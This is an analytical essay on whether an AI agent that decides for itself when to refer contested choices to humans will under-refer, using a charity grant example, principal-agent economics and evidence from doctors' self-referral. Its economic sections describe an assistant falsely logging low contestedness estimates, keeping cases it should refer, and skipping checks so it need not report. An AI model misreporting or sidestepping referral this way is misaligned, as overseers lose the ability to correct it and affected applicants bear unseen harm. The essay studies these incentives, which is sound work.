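# Conflict of interest when an AI judges its own need to refer decisions to humans

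## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

Someone has a conflict of interest when they must exercise judgement on another's behalf and stand to gain from one verdict over another. Artificial intelligence (AI) agents are programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. An agent can have a conflict of interest when its developers tell it to refer contested questions to a human instead of deciding them itself. The agent must first judge whether a question is contested, and it has a stake in that verdict if referring lowers the reward on which its developers trained it. The argument from conflict of interest concludes that such an agent will systematically underestimate how contested questions are.

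Suppose a charity runs a hardship fund for households behind on rent or heating. An AI assistant reads the applications, checks the documents and pays the grants. On a Friday afternoon, the fund has enough left for one grant, and two applicants qualify. One is a family whose heating went off on Monday and who applied the same day. The other is a pensioner with smaller arrears who has waited eleven weeks. The fund's rules require the assistant to help people in need and treat applicants fairly, but they don't specify whether the neediest come before those who have waited longest. Of the charity's five trustees, three would put need first and two would put waiting time first. The assistant can pay one applicant now or refer the choice to whichever trustee is on duty, who will answer on Monday. In training, its developers gave it one point for each application it closed the same day and half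 a point for each one it passed to a trustee.

Economists would call the assistant an agent, because it decides on behalf of the charity, and the charity its principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies these terms, which come from economics and the law of agency, to AI systems, along with the problem that the agent usually knows more than the principal about what it is doing. The assistant has read both files and found the clash between need and waiting time, but the trustees will know of the clash only if the assistant tells them. This allows moral hazard, in which an agent acts against the principal's interest because its conduct is hard to observe and others bear part of the loss. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) describes the problem as one of privately taken actions that change the odds of a shared outcome, and includes the delegation of decisions among its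 common cases, with insurance and labour contracts. Here the private action is the assistant's judgment that the case is routine, and the loss falls on the pensioner and on any trustee who would have objected.

The charity is not quite a single principal. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count an institution as one stakeholder only if it is aligned and organised enough for an AI system to model it as one person. The charity would meet that condition on most applications. But it is divided over how to weigh need against waiting time, and on that question the assistant serves five people who want different things from it. Donors and applicants may also have a claim to be heard.

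The half point comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training that gives a system's behaviour a reward score and adjusts the system's internal parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Over thousands of applications, a half-point gap between closing an application and passing it on can change what the assistant does. This gap is the private cost of referring, meaning the reward the agent loses when it refers, whatever the principal loses. The charity does lose something through a referral, perhaps twenty minutes of a trustee's time and a cold weekend for the family, but the argument depends on the possibility that the half point does not match that loss.

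### Contested questions and uncertain facts

Suppose the family's application gives its arrears as £900 and a letter from the landlord gives £600. The assistant does not know which figure is right, but a bank statement would show it. By contrast, all five trustees could read every document in both files and still split three to two on whether need or waiting time should come first. A question is contested when informed people who are entitled to a say disagree about it, not merely when the agent does not know the answer.

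The two call for different requests. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI agents, separates asking for a missing fact ("which of these two files do you mean?") from asking for permission, which an agent may need even when it knows every fact. The need for permission also differs from contestedness, since an agent may need the owner's permission for a deletion that nobody would dispute. In both cases, though, further research by the agent does not remove the reason to ask.

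A system can judge its own certainty well and still be bad at judging disagreement among people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, studied how well language models predict the way human annotators divide over a text, for example over whether it is hate speech. If a share *p* of annotators answer yes, the variance of their answers is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. They give the example of an item on which 60% of people choose one label and 40% the other. A model that predicts the majority label with complete confidence makes no calibration error, because it is right about the majority, but as a prediction of how people divide, its answer misses the 40%. The five trustees divide in the same proportions, so the variance is 0.24, close to the maximum.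 The assistant could be certain, and correct, that most trustees favour need, even though the question divides them about as evenly as five people can be divided.

Referral therefore depends on a separate quantity, the estimate of contestedness, which is the agent's own judgement of how likely the people entitled to decide are to reject its answer. If the assistant means to pay the family, and any of the five trustees is equally likely to be on duty, the accurate figure is 0.4. The figure depends on who decides and how. If the full board voted, the family would win three to two, and an assistant that knew the trustees' views would put the chance of rejection close to zero. That single probability would not show that two trustees still wanted a hearing.

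Confidence in an answer does not excuse the agent from asking. Critch and Krueger illustrate this with a doctor who is nearly certain that a bedridden but alert patient should have an anesthetic to help him sleep, and nearly certain that he will refuse it. The law requires his consent, so she must ask. Only her certainty that he will refuse bears on whether the decision is hers. They add that deference can go too far, as when the system that runs a city's electrical grid lets one person decide to shut it down.

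An agent that uses such estimates needs a referral threshold, the estimate above which it refers a decision to a human. Under-referral means referring less often than the principal would want if it knew what the agent knows, and over-referral means referring more often. If referring has a downside for the agent alone, the threshold rises by an amount that a simple formula can give.

### The five premises

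Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Authority: the agent's own estimate of contestedness decides whether it refers.
2. Cost: referring lowers the agent's reward.
3. Weak penalty: people seldom trace a wrongly settled question to the agent, so its reward seldom suffers for one.
4. Malleable estimate: the reward can shape the estimate, and not only the action that follows from it.
5. No independent check: nobody else assesses how contested the question is.
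6. Therefore, the agent systematically underestimates how contested questions are.

In this argument, "systematically" means that the assistant's mistakes tend to favour the verdict that serves its own interests. Anyone who judges whether a case is contested makes mistakes, but an assistant that sent trustees too many routine cases one week and too few hard ones the next would be unreliable without being biased.

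Anyone told to refer contested questions has to judge which questions are contested, so this authority is difficult to avoid. Kolt explains that human agents are expected under the common law to interpret the principal's instructions, to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to seek clarification. The agent is therefore the first to judge whether those circumstances have arisen. The trustees could reduce the assistant's authority by listing cases it must always refer, such as two applicants competing for the last grant. That would settle the Friday case, but it would not cover clashes of principle that the trustees have not foreseen, which are the ones for which they wanted an assistant with judgement.

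Developers can penalize referral without meaning to discourage it. A reward for speed penalizes it when a trustee takes until Monday to answer. A reward for helpfulness does so if the people who rate the assistant's work prefer a finished task to a question, and a reward for autonomy does so directly. The premise depends on a warranted referral scoring lower than a completed task, so it fails wherever developers give the referral as much credit.

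After the assistant pays the family, the pensioner receives a letter stating, correctly, that the week's money has run out. The letter doesn't mention that the assistant ranked need above waiting time, and the trustees who would have objected never find out. Had the assistant paid the grant into the wrong bank account, the family would have telephoned within days. A wrongly settled question of value is usually harder to detect than an error of fact like this, because its record looks like an ordinary decision. Kolt argues more generally that goals which are hard to build into a performance measure beforehand are also likely to be hard to measure afterwards. However, the premise is about how often such errors are discovered, which can differ between charities. If a charity's applicants appealed often and their appeals reached the developers' scoring procedure, the assistant would face an effective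 penalty for these errors.

The premise that the estimate is malleable is the least obvious of the five and most needs evidence. Reinforcement learning rates results and adjusts whatever produced them. Suppose that during training the assistant first classifies a case as routine or contested and then acts on the classification. A full point for closing the case reinforces both the payment and the "routine" classification that led to it. Unless someone scores the classification for accuracy, nothing corrects it. There is some evidence that training can move such estimates. Ni and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with one verifiable answer were worse at predicting strong human disagreement than related models tuned on human feedback. Their comparison involved no penalty for referring, so it doesn't show whether such a penalty would move the estimate, or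 in which direction.

A trustee could provide an independent check by, say, drawing every tenth paid case and judging whether it should have come to the board. Even a rough check could be useful. Holmstrom's paper is largely about this point, and derives the condition under which imperfect information about an agent's conduct improves on a contract that pays by results alone. A check can also supply the missing penalty, but only if its findings affect the reward used to train the assistant.

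Without the premise that the agent's estimate is malleable, the other four premises still give reason to expect under-referral, because an agent with an accurate estimate may act against that estimate when it benefits from acting and nobody checks. But they no longer give reason to expect that the estimate is wrong.

### What "underestimate" can mean

If an assistant pays the family without telling the trustees, people would ordinarily say it "underestimated" how contested the choice was. That could mean any of three quite different things happened. Suppose the accurate estimate is 0.4, as before, and the charity wants to be told about any choice with an estimate above 0.2.

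The assistant may have put the chance of rejection at 0.4 and paid anyway. It would then have recognised the question as contested, without underestimating anything, and paid because of the burden of referring it. People who work with AI tools do the same. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a formal model of such work, describes a person who accepts a machine's advice while knowing that their own judgement is more likely to be right, because overriding the advice takes more effort than the gain is worth. The paper attributes this to the incentives and not to irrationality. Pochampally's results are at least compatible with AI agents behaving this way, since every model tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action.

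The assistant may instead have held an estimate of 0.4 but entered 0.1 in the log that the trustees read. This is misreporting, and it presupposes that the system has an estimate distinct from the one it reports. Trustees who audited the assistant by reading its log would then be relying on a false record. They would do better to compare the log with other signs of what the system had computed, such as its answer to the same question when the answer had no consequences.

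The remaining possibility is that the estimate itself was 0.1. The assistant then follows its instructions and reports honestly, but the trustees still hear nothing, and they would find no broken rule if they searched its records. This is the outcome that the argument's conclusion literally describes, and it requires the estimate to be malleable.

Counting referrals does not distinguish the three, because in each the family receives the money and the duty trustee receives no message. Calling an estimate "too low" also requires a standard, and people disagree about when an agent should ask. Three annotators labelled the 156 scenarios for Pochampally, choosing between acting, asking permission, requesting a fact and refusing, and all three agreed on 79. If the trustees differ in the same way over which cases deserve their attention, no single referral rate is correct for the charity, although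 some rates would be too low for all the trustees.

### The positions in dispute

One position is that the conflict is structural, meaning that it arises whenever a party judges its own need to refer and gains by not referring. On this view, it affects physicians and programs alike, and greater intelligence does not remove it. An objection is that an AI system has no interests that could conflict with anything, and Kolt, writing in early 2025, found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest. A reply from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is that an agent uncertain about its principal's values already has a reason to ask. However, Critch and Krueger regard uncertainty about reward as only a partial solution to the related problem of keeping a system open to correction.

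Others accept that referring a decision has a downside but deny that this is a fault, because every question competes for the same person's limited attention, as *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out. They add that the bias can also favor referring, since in initial testing for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) models consistently declined to make important life decisions for users who asked them to. Finally, some argue that design can remove the conflict. For instance, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) suggests letting users set their own approval checkpoints, so that the agent would not decide whether to refer at those points.

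## The economic case: how a private cost of referring moves the decision

The charity and the assistant lose different amounts from a wrong decision and from a referral. An assistant that weighs its own losses correctly can therefore keep cases that the charity would want referred, even without bad character or poor judgement.

### Two thresholds

Let *q* be the chance that the people entitled to decide would reject the assistant's answer. An accurate estimate of contestedness would equal *q*. Let *L* be the charity's loss when the assistant acts on an answer they would have rejected, and *c* its loss from a referral, in trustees' time and delay. Assume for now that a referral always yields the right answer. The charity then loses *qL* on average if the assistant decides alone and *c* if it refers, so the charity wants a referral when *q* > *c*/*L*.

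Referring reduces the assistant's reward by *k*, the private cost of referring. A wrong decision reduces it by only *aL*, where *a* is the share of the charity's loss, *L*, that reaches the reward. If people trace one wrong decision in ten to the assistant, and its developers then deduct the whole loss, *a* is 0.1. The assistant does better by referring only when *q* > *k*/(*aL*).

If *L* = 100, *c* = 5, *k* = 6 and *a* = 0.3, the charity's threshold is 5/100, or 5%, and the assistant's is 6/30, or 20%. The assistant therefore wrongly keeps every question with *q* between 5% and 20%. At *q* = 10%, for instance, both calculate correctly, but the charity expects to lose 10 if the assistant decides and 5 if it refers, while the assistant expects to lose 3 by deciding and 6 by referring.

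With these numbers the assistant would refer the Friday grant, which had a 40% chance of rejection. If the loss were only 25, the charity's threshold would be 20%, the figure used earlier, and the assistant's would be 80%. The grant's 40% chance of rejection falls between the two, so the assistant would pay the family without consulting the duty trustee.

Dividing one threshold by the other cancels the loss *L* and shows that the assistant under-refers when *k* is greater than *a* times *c*, which means it bears a larger share of the cost of referring than of the cost of being wrong. In the main example, it bears 120% of the cost of referring (6 against 5) and 30% of the loss. A penalty for referring is not enough by itself to make the assistant under-refer. With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, its threshold is 2% and it refers too much.

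| *k* | *a* | Assistant's threshold | Result when *L* = 100 and *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 20% | Under-referral |
| 6 | 0.06 | 100% | No referrals at all |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 5% | Same threshold as the charity |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% | Over-referral |

The harm from wrongly keeping any single question also has a ceiling, *k*/*a* − *c*. Such a question has an expected loss between *c* and *k*/*a*, here between 5 and 20, so keeping it raises the charity's expected loss by at most 15 compared with referring it. Raising *L* to 1,000 lowers the thresholds to 0.5% and 2% but leaves the ceiling at 15. The ceiling rises if *k* grows or if *a* or *c* shrinks. The argument is therefore strongest where wrong decisions go undetected, and those are not necessarily the cases where they matter most.

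### From a high threshold to a false report

So far the assistant knows *q* and acts on it. It refers too few decisions, but not because it underestimates *q*. Suppose the trustees notice that it keeps too many decisions and tell it to refer whenever its estimate is above 5%. This rule would solve the problem if the trustees could see *q*, but they see only the number that the assistant enters in its log.

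If *q* = 12%, an honest entry obliges the assistant to refer, which costs it 6. A false entry of 4% lets it pay the grant with an expected penalty of 3.6, so it gains 2.4 by misreporting. In general, the gain from keeping a case is 6 − 30*q*, which is positive whenever *q* is below 20%. The assistant therefore does better by reporting less than 5% whenever *q* is between 5% and 20%, and the rule has moved the bias from the decision to the report. An assistant with *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.5 has the opposite incentive, because it gains by overstating any estimate between 2% and 5%.

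This assumes that the assistant loses nothing by making a false entry. If it could expect to lose 3 for each one, it would gain only when *q* was below 10%, and an expected loss of 4.5 would remove the incentive. Small penalties have little effect. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, takes a model of free communication, adds a channel on which the sender loses something by misreporting, and finds that the two models become almost the same as that loss shrinks. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in other models the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it, because the receiver can verify it. That assumption would suit a bank statement better than it suits contestedness, since nobody can verify that two trustees would object without asking them.

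A trustee who understood the assistant's incentives would not take the log's entries literally. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study a better-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. They prove that in equilibrium the sender reports only which of several intervals its observation lies in, and that reports can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar. They assume that the private information is a single number and that the receiver interprets the report correctly, given the sender's incentives. In the charity's case, the trustees would read "below 5%" as "below 20%", so they would not be deceived, but they could not tell a 1% case from a 15% case.

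Suppose the log puts 100 applications below 5%, but 90 actually have a 1% chance of rejection and ten have a 15% chance. Leaving them all with the assistant costs the charity 240 on average (90 × 1 + 10 × 15), while reviewing all 100 costs 500. Reviewing only the ten would bring the total down to 140, but the log doesn't show which ten they are. Well-informed trustees would therefore leave all 100 with the assistant, even though they knew it should have referred ten of them. If 40 of the 100 were 15% cases, leaving them all would cost 660 on average, so well-informed trustees would ignore the log and review everything, while trustees who believed the log would still leave them all with the assistant.

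If the assistant never finds out that a case is contested, it does not have to enter anything false. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models a sender who decides how much to learn, at a cost, before reporting. In this model, the sender does not acquire information it would withhold. Checking for a clash between need and waiting time takes some computation, and an assistant that would enter "below 5%" whatever it found has no reason to check.

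This brings the economics closest to the claim that the agent literally underestimates, but ignorance doesn't have to make estimates low. An assistant that never looked at the 100 applications could enter 2.4% for each, which is the correct average. That estimate would be too high for the 90 routine cases and far too low for the ten that should have gone to a trustee, but an auditor who checked only the average would not detect either error.

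### Why developers cannot simply set the right penalty

If developers knew all these quantities, they could set *k* equal to *a* times *c*, and the two thresholds would coincide. The theory of hidden action explains what prevents this. In his 1979 model, Holmstrom writes the agent's utility as its utility from pay minus the disutility of its effort. Effort raises the principal's expected payoff, but only the agent bears the disutility, so their objectives differ. In the charity's case, *k* corresponds to that disutility.

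Holmstrom assumes a risk-averse agent because Harris and Raviv (1979) had shown that a principal gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral one. The best division of risk already solves the problem, since a risk-neutral agent can take on the whole result of its decisions. In the threshold model this means *a* = 1 and *k* = *c*, so the bias disappears. Reinforcement learning ordinarily aims to maximize average reward, which is risk-neutral about reward, so this result might seem to refute the structural view for AI agents.

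The developers can make the assistant bear only the results they can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, point out that an agency problem can arise even without risk aversion when the principal's benefit is too poorly observed to be transferred to the agent. Similarly, nobody at the charity knows about the pensioner's loss, so nobody can make the assistant bear it.

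Their paper is mainly about agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They use the example of the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and written expression to drill the basic skills in the tests, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than rewarding the measurable part of the job. More generally, the case for rewarding one task weakens as performance in competing tasks becomes harder to measure. The formal model assumes that pay rises linearly with measured performance, that measurement errors are normally distributed, and that the agent's costs depend only on total effort. The last assumption makes the tasks compete, because attention to one raises the cost of attending to another.

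The assistant's developers can count the applications it closes far more easily than the clashes of principle it notices. Giving it a point for each closure could therefore lead it to look less for such clashes, even if it lost no points for referring. This effect depends on whether closing applications and looking for clashes compete for computation. They do if the assistant has a fixed budget for each batch of files, but much of the effect disappears if it can read every file for as long as it likes.

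A fixed wage is also harder to imitate than it seems. Giving closed and referred applications the same score sets *k*, and therefore the assistant's threshold, to zero. If wrong decisions still carry any penalty, the assistant then refers every application it has the slightest doubt about. A true fixed wage would also remove that penalty, leaving the assistant with no incentive either way.

### Why a principal may still delegate

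The structural view also needs an explanation of why the charity leaves a biased assistant in charge when it could take back every decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the outcome. In their model, a principal and an agent each put effort into learning how good the projects are. If the principal learns, she picks the project she likes best. If she doesn't, she approves the agent's proposal, because a blind choice could be worse. Similarly, a trustee who has time to study only one in ten referred cases has formal authority over all of them but real authority only over those they study.

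They find that real authority passes to the agent when the principal has many subordinates or when a decision is urgent. Both conditions are common when one person supervises software, and they weaken the assumption that a referral yields the right answer. Suppose a hurried trustee corrects only half the answers she would have rejected if she had read them properly. A referral then saves half as much, so the charity's threshold doubles to 10% and the assistant's to 40%. The condition for under-referral stays the same, but fewer cases are worth referring.

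Aghion and Tirole also give the agent a reason to keep quiet apart from any fee for each referral. The agent may have information that would help his superior investigate. If their aims are far enough apart, he does better to withhold it, because she would use what she learned to overrule him. The result assumes that the agent gets a private benefit from his favourite project, such as better career prospects or less work, and in the basic model he does not respond to money at all. It also assumes that the parties cannot specify the projects in a contract beforehand, and that each party's favourite still leaves the other with some gain. This model fits an assistant that responds only to its score less well than the threshold model does, unless training happens to reward the assistant for getting its own proposal accepted.

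Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) makes an even stronger case for delegating. It finds that a principal does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask it for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing control by delegating and losing information by asking, because a biased adviser's report is vague. The charity with 100 applications faces a similar trade-off. With ten hard cases, it loses less by tolerating the bias than by reviewing everything. Dessein's paper also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which weakens the case for adding a human veto.

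These conclusions depend on what the agent knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* compares delegation with advice from a perfectly informed expert. *Informational control and organizational design* reverses the result for modest conflicts by letting the principal limit how precisely the expert is informed. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn. An expert with authority learns which action suits it best and takes it. In some problems, an expert that has to persuade someone else gathers information equally useful to both sides, and communication then beats delegation. An assistant that had to present the Friday case to a trustee might therefore look for considerations it would have ignored if it were paying the grant itself.

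### Referrals between experts

The economic model closest to the assistant's task is in Garicano and Santos's *Referrals* (2004), where an expert diagnoses a case and then either handles it or refers it to another expert. Only the diagnosing expert knows what the case is worth, and nobody can verify how hard another expert works on it. Valuable cases benefit most from skill, so a less skilled expert should refer them to a more skilled one and keep the rest.

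Garicano and Santos prove that a fixed referral fee works when cases flow from more skilled to less skilled experts, because the more skilled expert is glad to give away the least valuable ones. No fixed fee works when cases flow the other way, because any fee large enough to make a junior lawyer refer a strong injury claim also makes him refer weak ones. He could instead take a share of the proceeds, but then the senior lawyer keeps less of what she earns and has less reason to work hard. Above a certain value, the arrangements needed to keep both lawyers honest become so wasteful that the junior lawyer keeps the claim, so the most valuable cases are not referred.

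The assistant's referrals also go upwards, to a trustee who has the right to decide but not necessarily more skill. The half point for a referral resembles a fixed fee. If wrong decisions never affected the assistant's reward, so that *a* was zero, it would keep every case when a referral scored less than a closure and refer every case when a referral scored more. No fixed credit could then separate routine cases from contested ones. If *a* is above zero, the expected penalty grows with *q*, so a well-chosen credit can separate them. How far the theorem applies to AI agents therefore depends on how often someone discovers their mistakes.

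The result about the most valuable cases transfers less easily. A lawyer earns more by keeping a strong claim than a weak one, whereas the assistant earns one point for any application it closes, so it has no special reason to keep important ones unless its reward grows with their importance. But both are rewarded for the cases they keep, and the 2001 working paper by Garicano and Santos attributes the weakness of referral markets to very strong incentives of this kind. Lawyers who form a partnership agree in advance to share income from all their cases, which gives them less reason to keep a case, but they then work less hard on some of the cases they do keep.

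### The principal's cost is real

An agent that seldom refers decisions may be saving its principal's time and attention, which Aghion and Tirole call an "unpriced scarce corporate resource". *When Should AI Agents Ask?* offers a way to value that resource. The paper models several AI agents that share one person, who is available only part of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each agent can search past records for what it needs, ask the person, or do other work.

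When the agents cannot find answers by searching and have no other work, each pair of waiting questions adds a cost equal to the smaller of their two daily delay costs times the average wait for the person in days. Suppose one unfinished task costs 4 a day, another costs 1, and the person is available on half of all days. The more urgent question goes first and the other waits two extra days on average, so sharing the person adds a cost of 2. The assumption that searching fails suits contested questions well, because records cannot settle them.

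The price rises quickly as the queue grows. If nine questions are already waiting and each unfinished task costs 1 a day, adding a tenth like them creates nine new pairs and a further cost of 18. On the scale of the charity's example, that would raise *c* from 5 to 23 and the charity's threshold to 23%. The assistant's threshold would still be 20%, so the assistant that referred too little would now refer slightly too much, even though its incentives hadn't changed.

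Agents that ignore the queue ask too often in this model. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy that weighed each task separately used an average of 2.67 human answers, compared with 2.55 for the optimal policy. Counting the delay that each question causes for other tasks cut total costs by an average of 1.1% in these small sets and by 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks. An agent that bears only the delay to its own task bears less than the full cost of asking, which is the over-referral case of the threshold condition. Developers who add a charge for each question may therefore be correcting a bias, provided the charge is not too high.

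A low number of questions also doesn't show that an agent is using the person's time well. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with nothing else to do searches first and asks only if the search fails, while an agent with other work asks at once and keeps working while it waits. Asking at once raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it is the better policy when the agent has other work. The charity's assistant could likewise send the Friday case to a trustee and spend the weekend on other applications, so the delay would fall mainly on the two applicants.

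However, the model cannot show whether real agents refer too little. A central controller makes every decision to minimise the total cost, so no agent has a reward of its own to protect. The missing information is a fact or preference that the person can supply, the person always answers correctly, and no agent may act on a guess. An agent in the model therefore cannot make the mistake at issue for the charity, which is paying the family without asking.

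## What happens when professionals judge their own need to refer

Doctors and judges often have to decide whether a case should go to someone else, and some of them benefit from deciding one way. On the structural view, this conflict comes from their position, not their character, so their decisions should shift when their incentives do. The best evidence comes from medicine, because insurers keep records of what doctors did with millions of patients, and governments have changed what doctors earn from those decisions several times.

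### Urologists who own radiotherapy machines

A urologist usually performs the biopsy that detects prostate cancer and then advises the patient on treatment. The options for low-risk cancer include surgery, brachytherapy (radioactive sources implanted in the prostate) and intensity-modulated radiation therapy, or IMRT (shaped beams aimed at the tumour from outside the body). Doctors often regard these as equally appropriate, but the risks differ. Surgery causes more short-term urinary problems and erectile dysfunction, while IMRT can affect the bowel. The choice therefore depends partly on which risks the patient would rather take, and more medical knowledge would not settle that.

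In medicine, self-referral means sending a patient to a service from which the referring doctor profits, so it is closer to keeping a case than to handing it over. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Medicare* (2013), a course of IMRT, a type of radiotherapy, takes about 45 sessions for prostate cancer. In 2010 Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, paid doctors' offices about $511 a session, or roughly $23,000 a course, before the practice's machine and staff costs. A urologist who sends the patient to an outside radiotherapy centre earns none of that money.

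Mitchell (2013), in *Urologists' use of intensity-modulated radiation therapy for prostate cancer*, used Medicare claims from 2005 to 2010 to compare 35 urology groups that acquired IMRT services with 35 matched groups that did not. The rate of IMRT use rose from 13.1% before ownership to 32.3% during it among the owners, and from 14.3% to 15.6% among the other groups. The owners' increase was 17.9 percentage points larger, or 16.4 after statistical adjustment for other differences. Comparing the increases, a method called difference in differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both sets of groups equally, such as a new guideline. Mitchell also compared 11 self-referring groups with urologists employed at 11 cancer centres. The groups' rate rose by 33 points, while the centres' rate stayed at 8%.

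The American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO), which paid for the study, had an interest in the result. Its members deliver radiotherapy, and those who work outside urology groups can lose patients when urologists buy their own machines. Imaging Technology News (2013) reported that an association of urologists called the data flawed. But GAO, working for members of Congress, found much the same thing in its own analysis of Medicare claims, which followed the patients of three sets of doctors and other providers.

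| Providers | Patients diagnosed in 2007 and sent for IMRT | Patients diagnosed in 2009 and sent for IMRT |
|---|---|---|
| Began self-referring in 2008 or 2009 | 37.0% | 54.2% |
| Did not self-refer | 31.4% | 33.1% |
| Self-referred throughout | 55.7% | 52.9% |

The rate of IMRT use rose 15.5 points more among the new self-referrers than among those who never self-referred, which is close to Mitchell's adjusted figure. The new self-referrers already favoured IMRT slightly in 2007, which suggests that enthusiasm for the treatment is one reason for buying the machine. That enthusiasm doesn't explain why their rate then rose by 17 points in two years.

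The American Urological Association told GAO that patients had only moved from hospitals to doctors' offices, since the total number of IMRT sessions had been flat since 2007. GAO replied that the number of newly diagnosed patients had fallen by about a fifth, while the share sent for IMRT had risen from 33.7% to 36.8%. The overall rise was small because the new self-referrers saw only about one patient in ten. The association also objected that guidelines had turned against brachytherapy as the sole treatment for riskier cancers. GAO had clinical records only for patients in New York, where the gap between self-referring providers and others was widest for low-risk cancer, which the guideline change did not affect. Self-referring providers were 91% more likely than others to send low-risk patients for IMRT, and 33% more likely to send high-risk patients.

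This pattern fits the conflict-of-interest argument fairly well. Several treatments are appropriate for low-risk cancer, so a doctor can recommend the profitable one without doing anything a colleague would call a mistake. The gap narrowed for high-risk patients partly because providers with no financial stake also sent more of them for IMRT.

The Large Urology Group Practice Association attributed the increase to patients' preferences and to easier access to radiation oncologists, who might naturally recommend radiation. GAO doubted this because referral rates differed between two kinds of self-referring practice. Providers in groups made up mostly of urologists and cancer specialists referred about 52% of their patients for IMRT. Providers in large groups with many specialties referred about 36%, not far above the 33% among providers who did not self-refer, even though their patients probably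 also had a radiation oncologist in the building. One possible reason, which GAO did not test, is that referrals depend on the size of the doctor's financial stake, and a urologist who shares the machine's profits with dozens of other doctors gains little from each patient.

The same association argued that all treatment sites have essentially the same incentive to perform the services they are paid for. This does little to challenge the structural view, though it may be a fair objection to singling out urologists. The association also pointed out that self-referring providers put nearly as many patients under active surveillance (monitoring without treatment) as other providers did, 21.0% against 22.9%. The financial stake seems mainly to have affected which treatment patients received, and much less whether they were treated at all. NEJM Journal Watch notes that Mitchell's study did not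 evaluate whether the treatment was appropriate.

### Pathology, imaging and physical therapy

GAO examined three other services that doctors could provide within their own practices. GAO's *Medicare* report on anatomic pathology, the laboratory examination of tissue samples, estimated that self-referring providers ordered over 918,000 more services in 2010 than they would have if they had ordered them at the same rates as other providers. These extra services cost Medicare about $69 million. The estimate counts both extra biopsies and extra laboratory services for each biopsy. GAO also found that providers who self-referred for advanced imaging tended to use more of it.

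The results for physical therapy were more mixed. GAO's *Medicare Physical Therapy* (2014) covers family doctors, internists and orthopaedic surgeons, who could profit by referring patients to a therapist in their own practice. In urban areas, self-referring family doctors sent 43% to 87% more patients for therapy than other family doctors with practices of similar size, and although they generated 12% to 28% fewer services per patient, they still generated more therapy overall. But self-referring orthopaedic surgeons usually generated slightly less therapy than other orthopaedic surgeons, and in rural areas the same was usually true of all three specialties. Between 2004 and 2010, self-referred therapy stayed flat at about 320 services per 1,000 Medicare patients, while therapy referred without a financial tie grew by 41%.

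The before-and-after comparison looks more like the IMRT results. Family doctors who began self-referring in 2009 increased their therapy referrals by 33% between 2008 and 2010, compared with 14% for those who never self-referred. The president of the orthopaedic surgeons' academy said in Becker's Spine Review's *GAO Report* that the study confirmed that his members use in-office services responsibly. But in a statement published by the House Ways and Means Committee Democrats, Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked for the study, called its findings "less clear" than those of the earlier reports.

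An owner profits from longer treatment as well as from more patients, so the financial explanation on its own predicts more of both. Defenders of self-referral argue that independent therapists have their own reason to prolong treatment. If so, the financial explanation could still hold, because the owners' patients may have received fewer services only by comparison with patients whom the independents overtreated. But if the explanation fits either result, this result gives it little support. Having a therapist nearby may also make it easy to refer patients with milder problems, who need fewer sessions, even without a financial motive.

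Another weakness of the comparison of patient numbers is that GAO classed a doctor as self-referring if even one patient went to a therapist with whom the doctor had a financial relationship. Doctors who send many patients for therapy are more likely to meet that condition, so the definition makes self-referring doctors look like heavy referrers. The physical therapy report suggests that a financial stake can change how doctors in some specialties behave without reliably increasing the total amount of therapy.

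### Family doctors for whom referring is costly or free

A urologist chooses between treatments, but a family doctor who acts as a gatekeeper to specialists decides whether to refer the patient at all, which is closer to the position of the charity's assistant.

From 1991 to 1999, English general practices could volunteer to become fundholders. The local health authority gave each fundholding practice a budget, from which it paid for certain planned operations for its patients, and the practice kept any surplus. The doctors could not pay themselves from the surplus, but they could spend it on patient services or the practice's premises. They might recover money spent on the premises when they sold the building. For other practices, the health authority paid for the operations directly.

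*The Effects of Budgets on Doctors Behaviour* (Dusheiko, Gravelle and colleagues, 2003) models a practice that refers each patient whose expected benefit exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with the price the practice faces. A fundholder faced the full price of an operation, *p*. Other practices bore only their share of the strain on the authority's budget, which the model sets at *p*/100 because a typical authority had about 100 practices. An operation priced at £1,000 would cost a fundholder £1,000 and any other practice £10.

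Doctors had chosen whether to join the scheme, so comparing the two kinds of practice directly would be misleading. Dusheiko and colleagues instead studied what changed when the scheme was abolished in April 1999, which put every practice under the same arrangements. Their main data cover 7,105 practices for two years on either side of that date. In 1997/98 fundholders had 3.44 fewer planned admissions per 1,000 patients than comparable practices, against an average of about 61.5. By 2000/01 the gap had narrowed by 1.96. On this estimate, the budget accounted for 57% of the original gap, and differences between doctors who joined and those who did not accounted for the other 43%. The budget had reduced fundholders' planned admissions by about 3.3%.

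The published version, *The effect of financial incentives on gatekeeping doctors* (Dusheiko, Gravelle and Jacobs, 2005), estimates that admissions rose by between 3.5% and 5.1% after abolition, and by around 8% for practices that had joined early.

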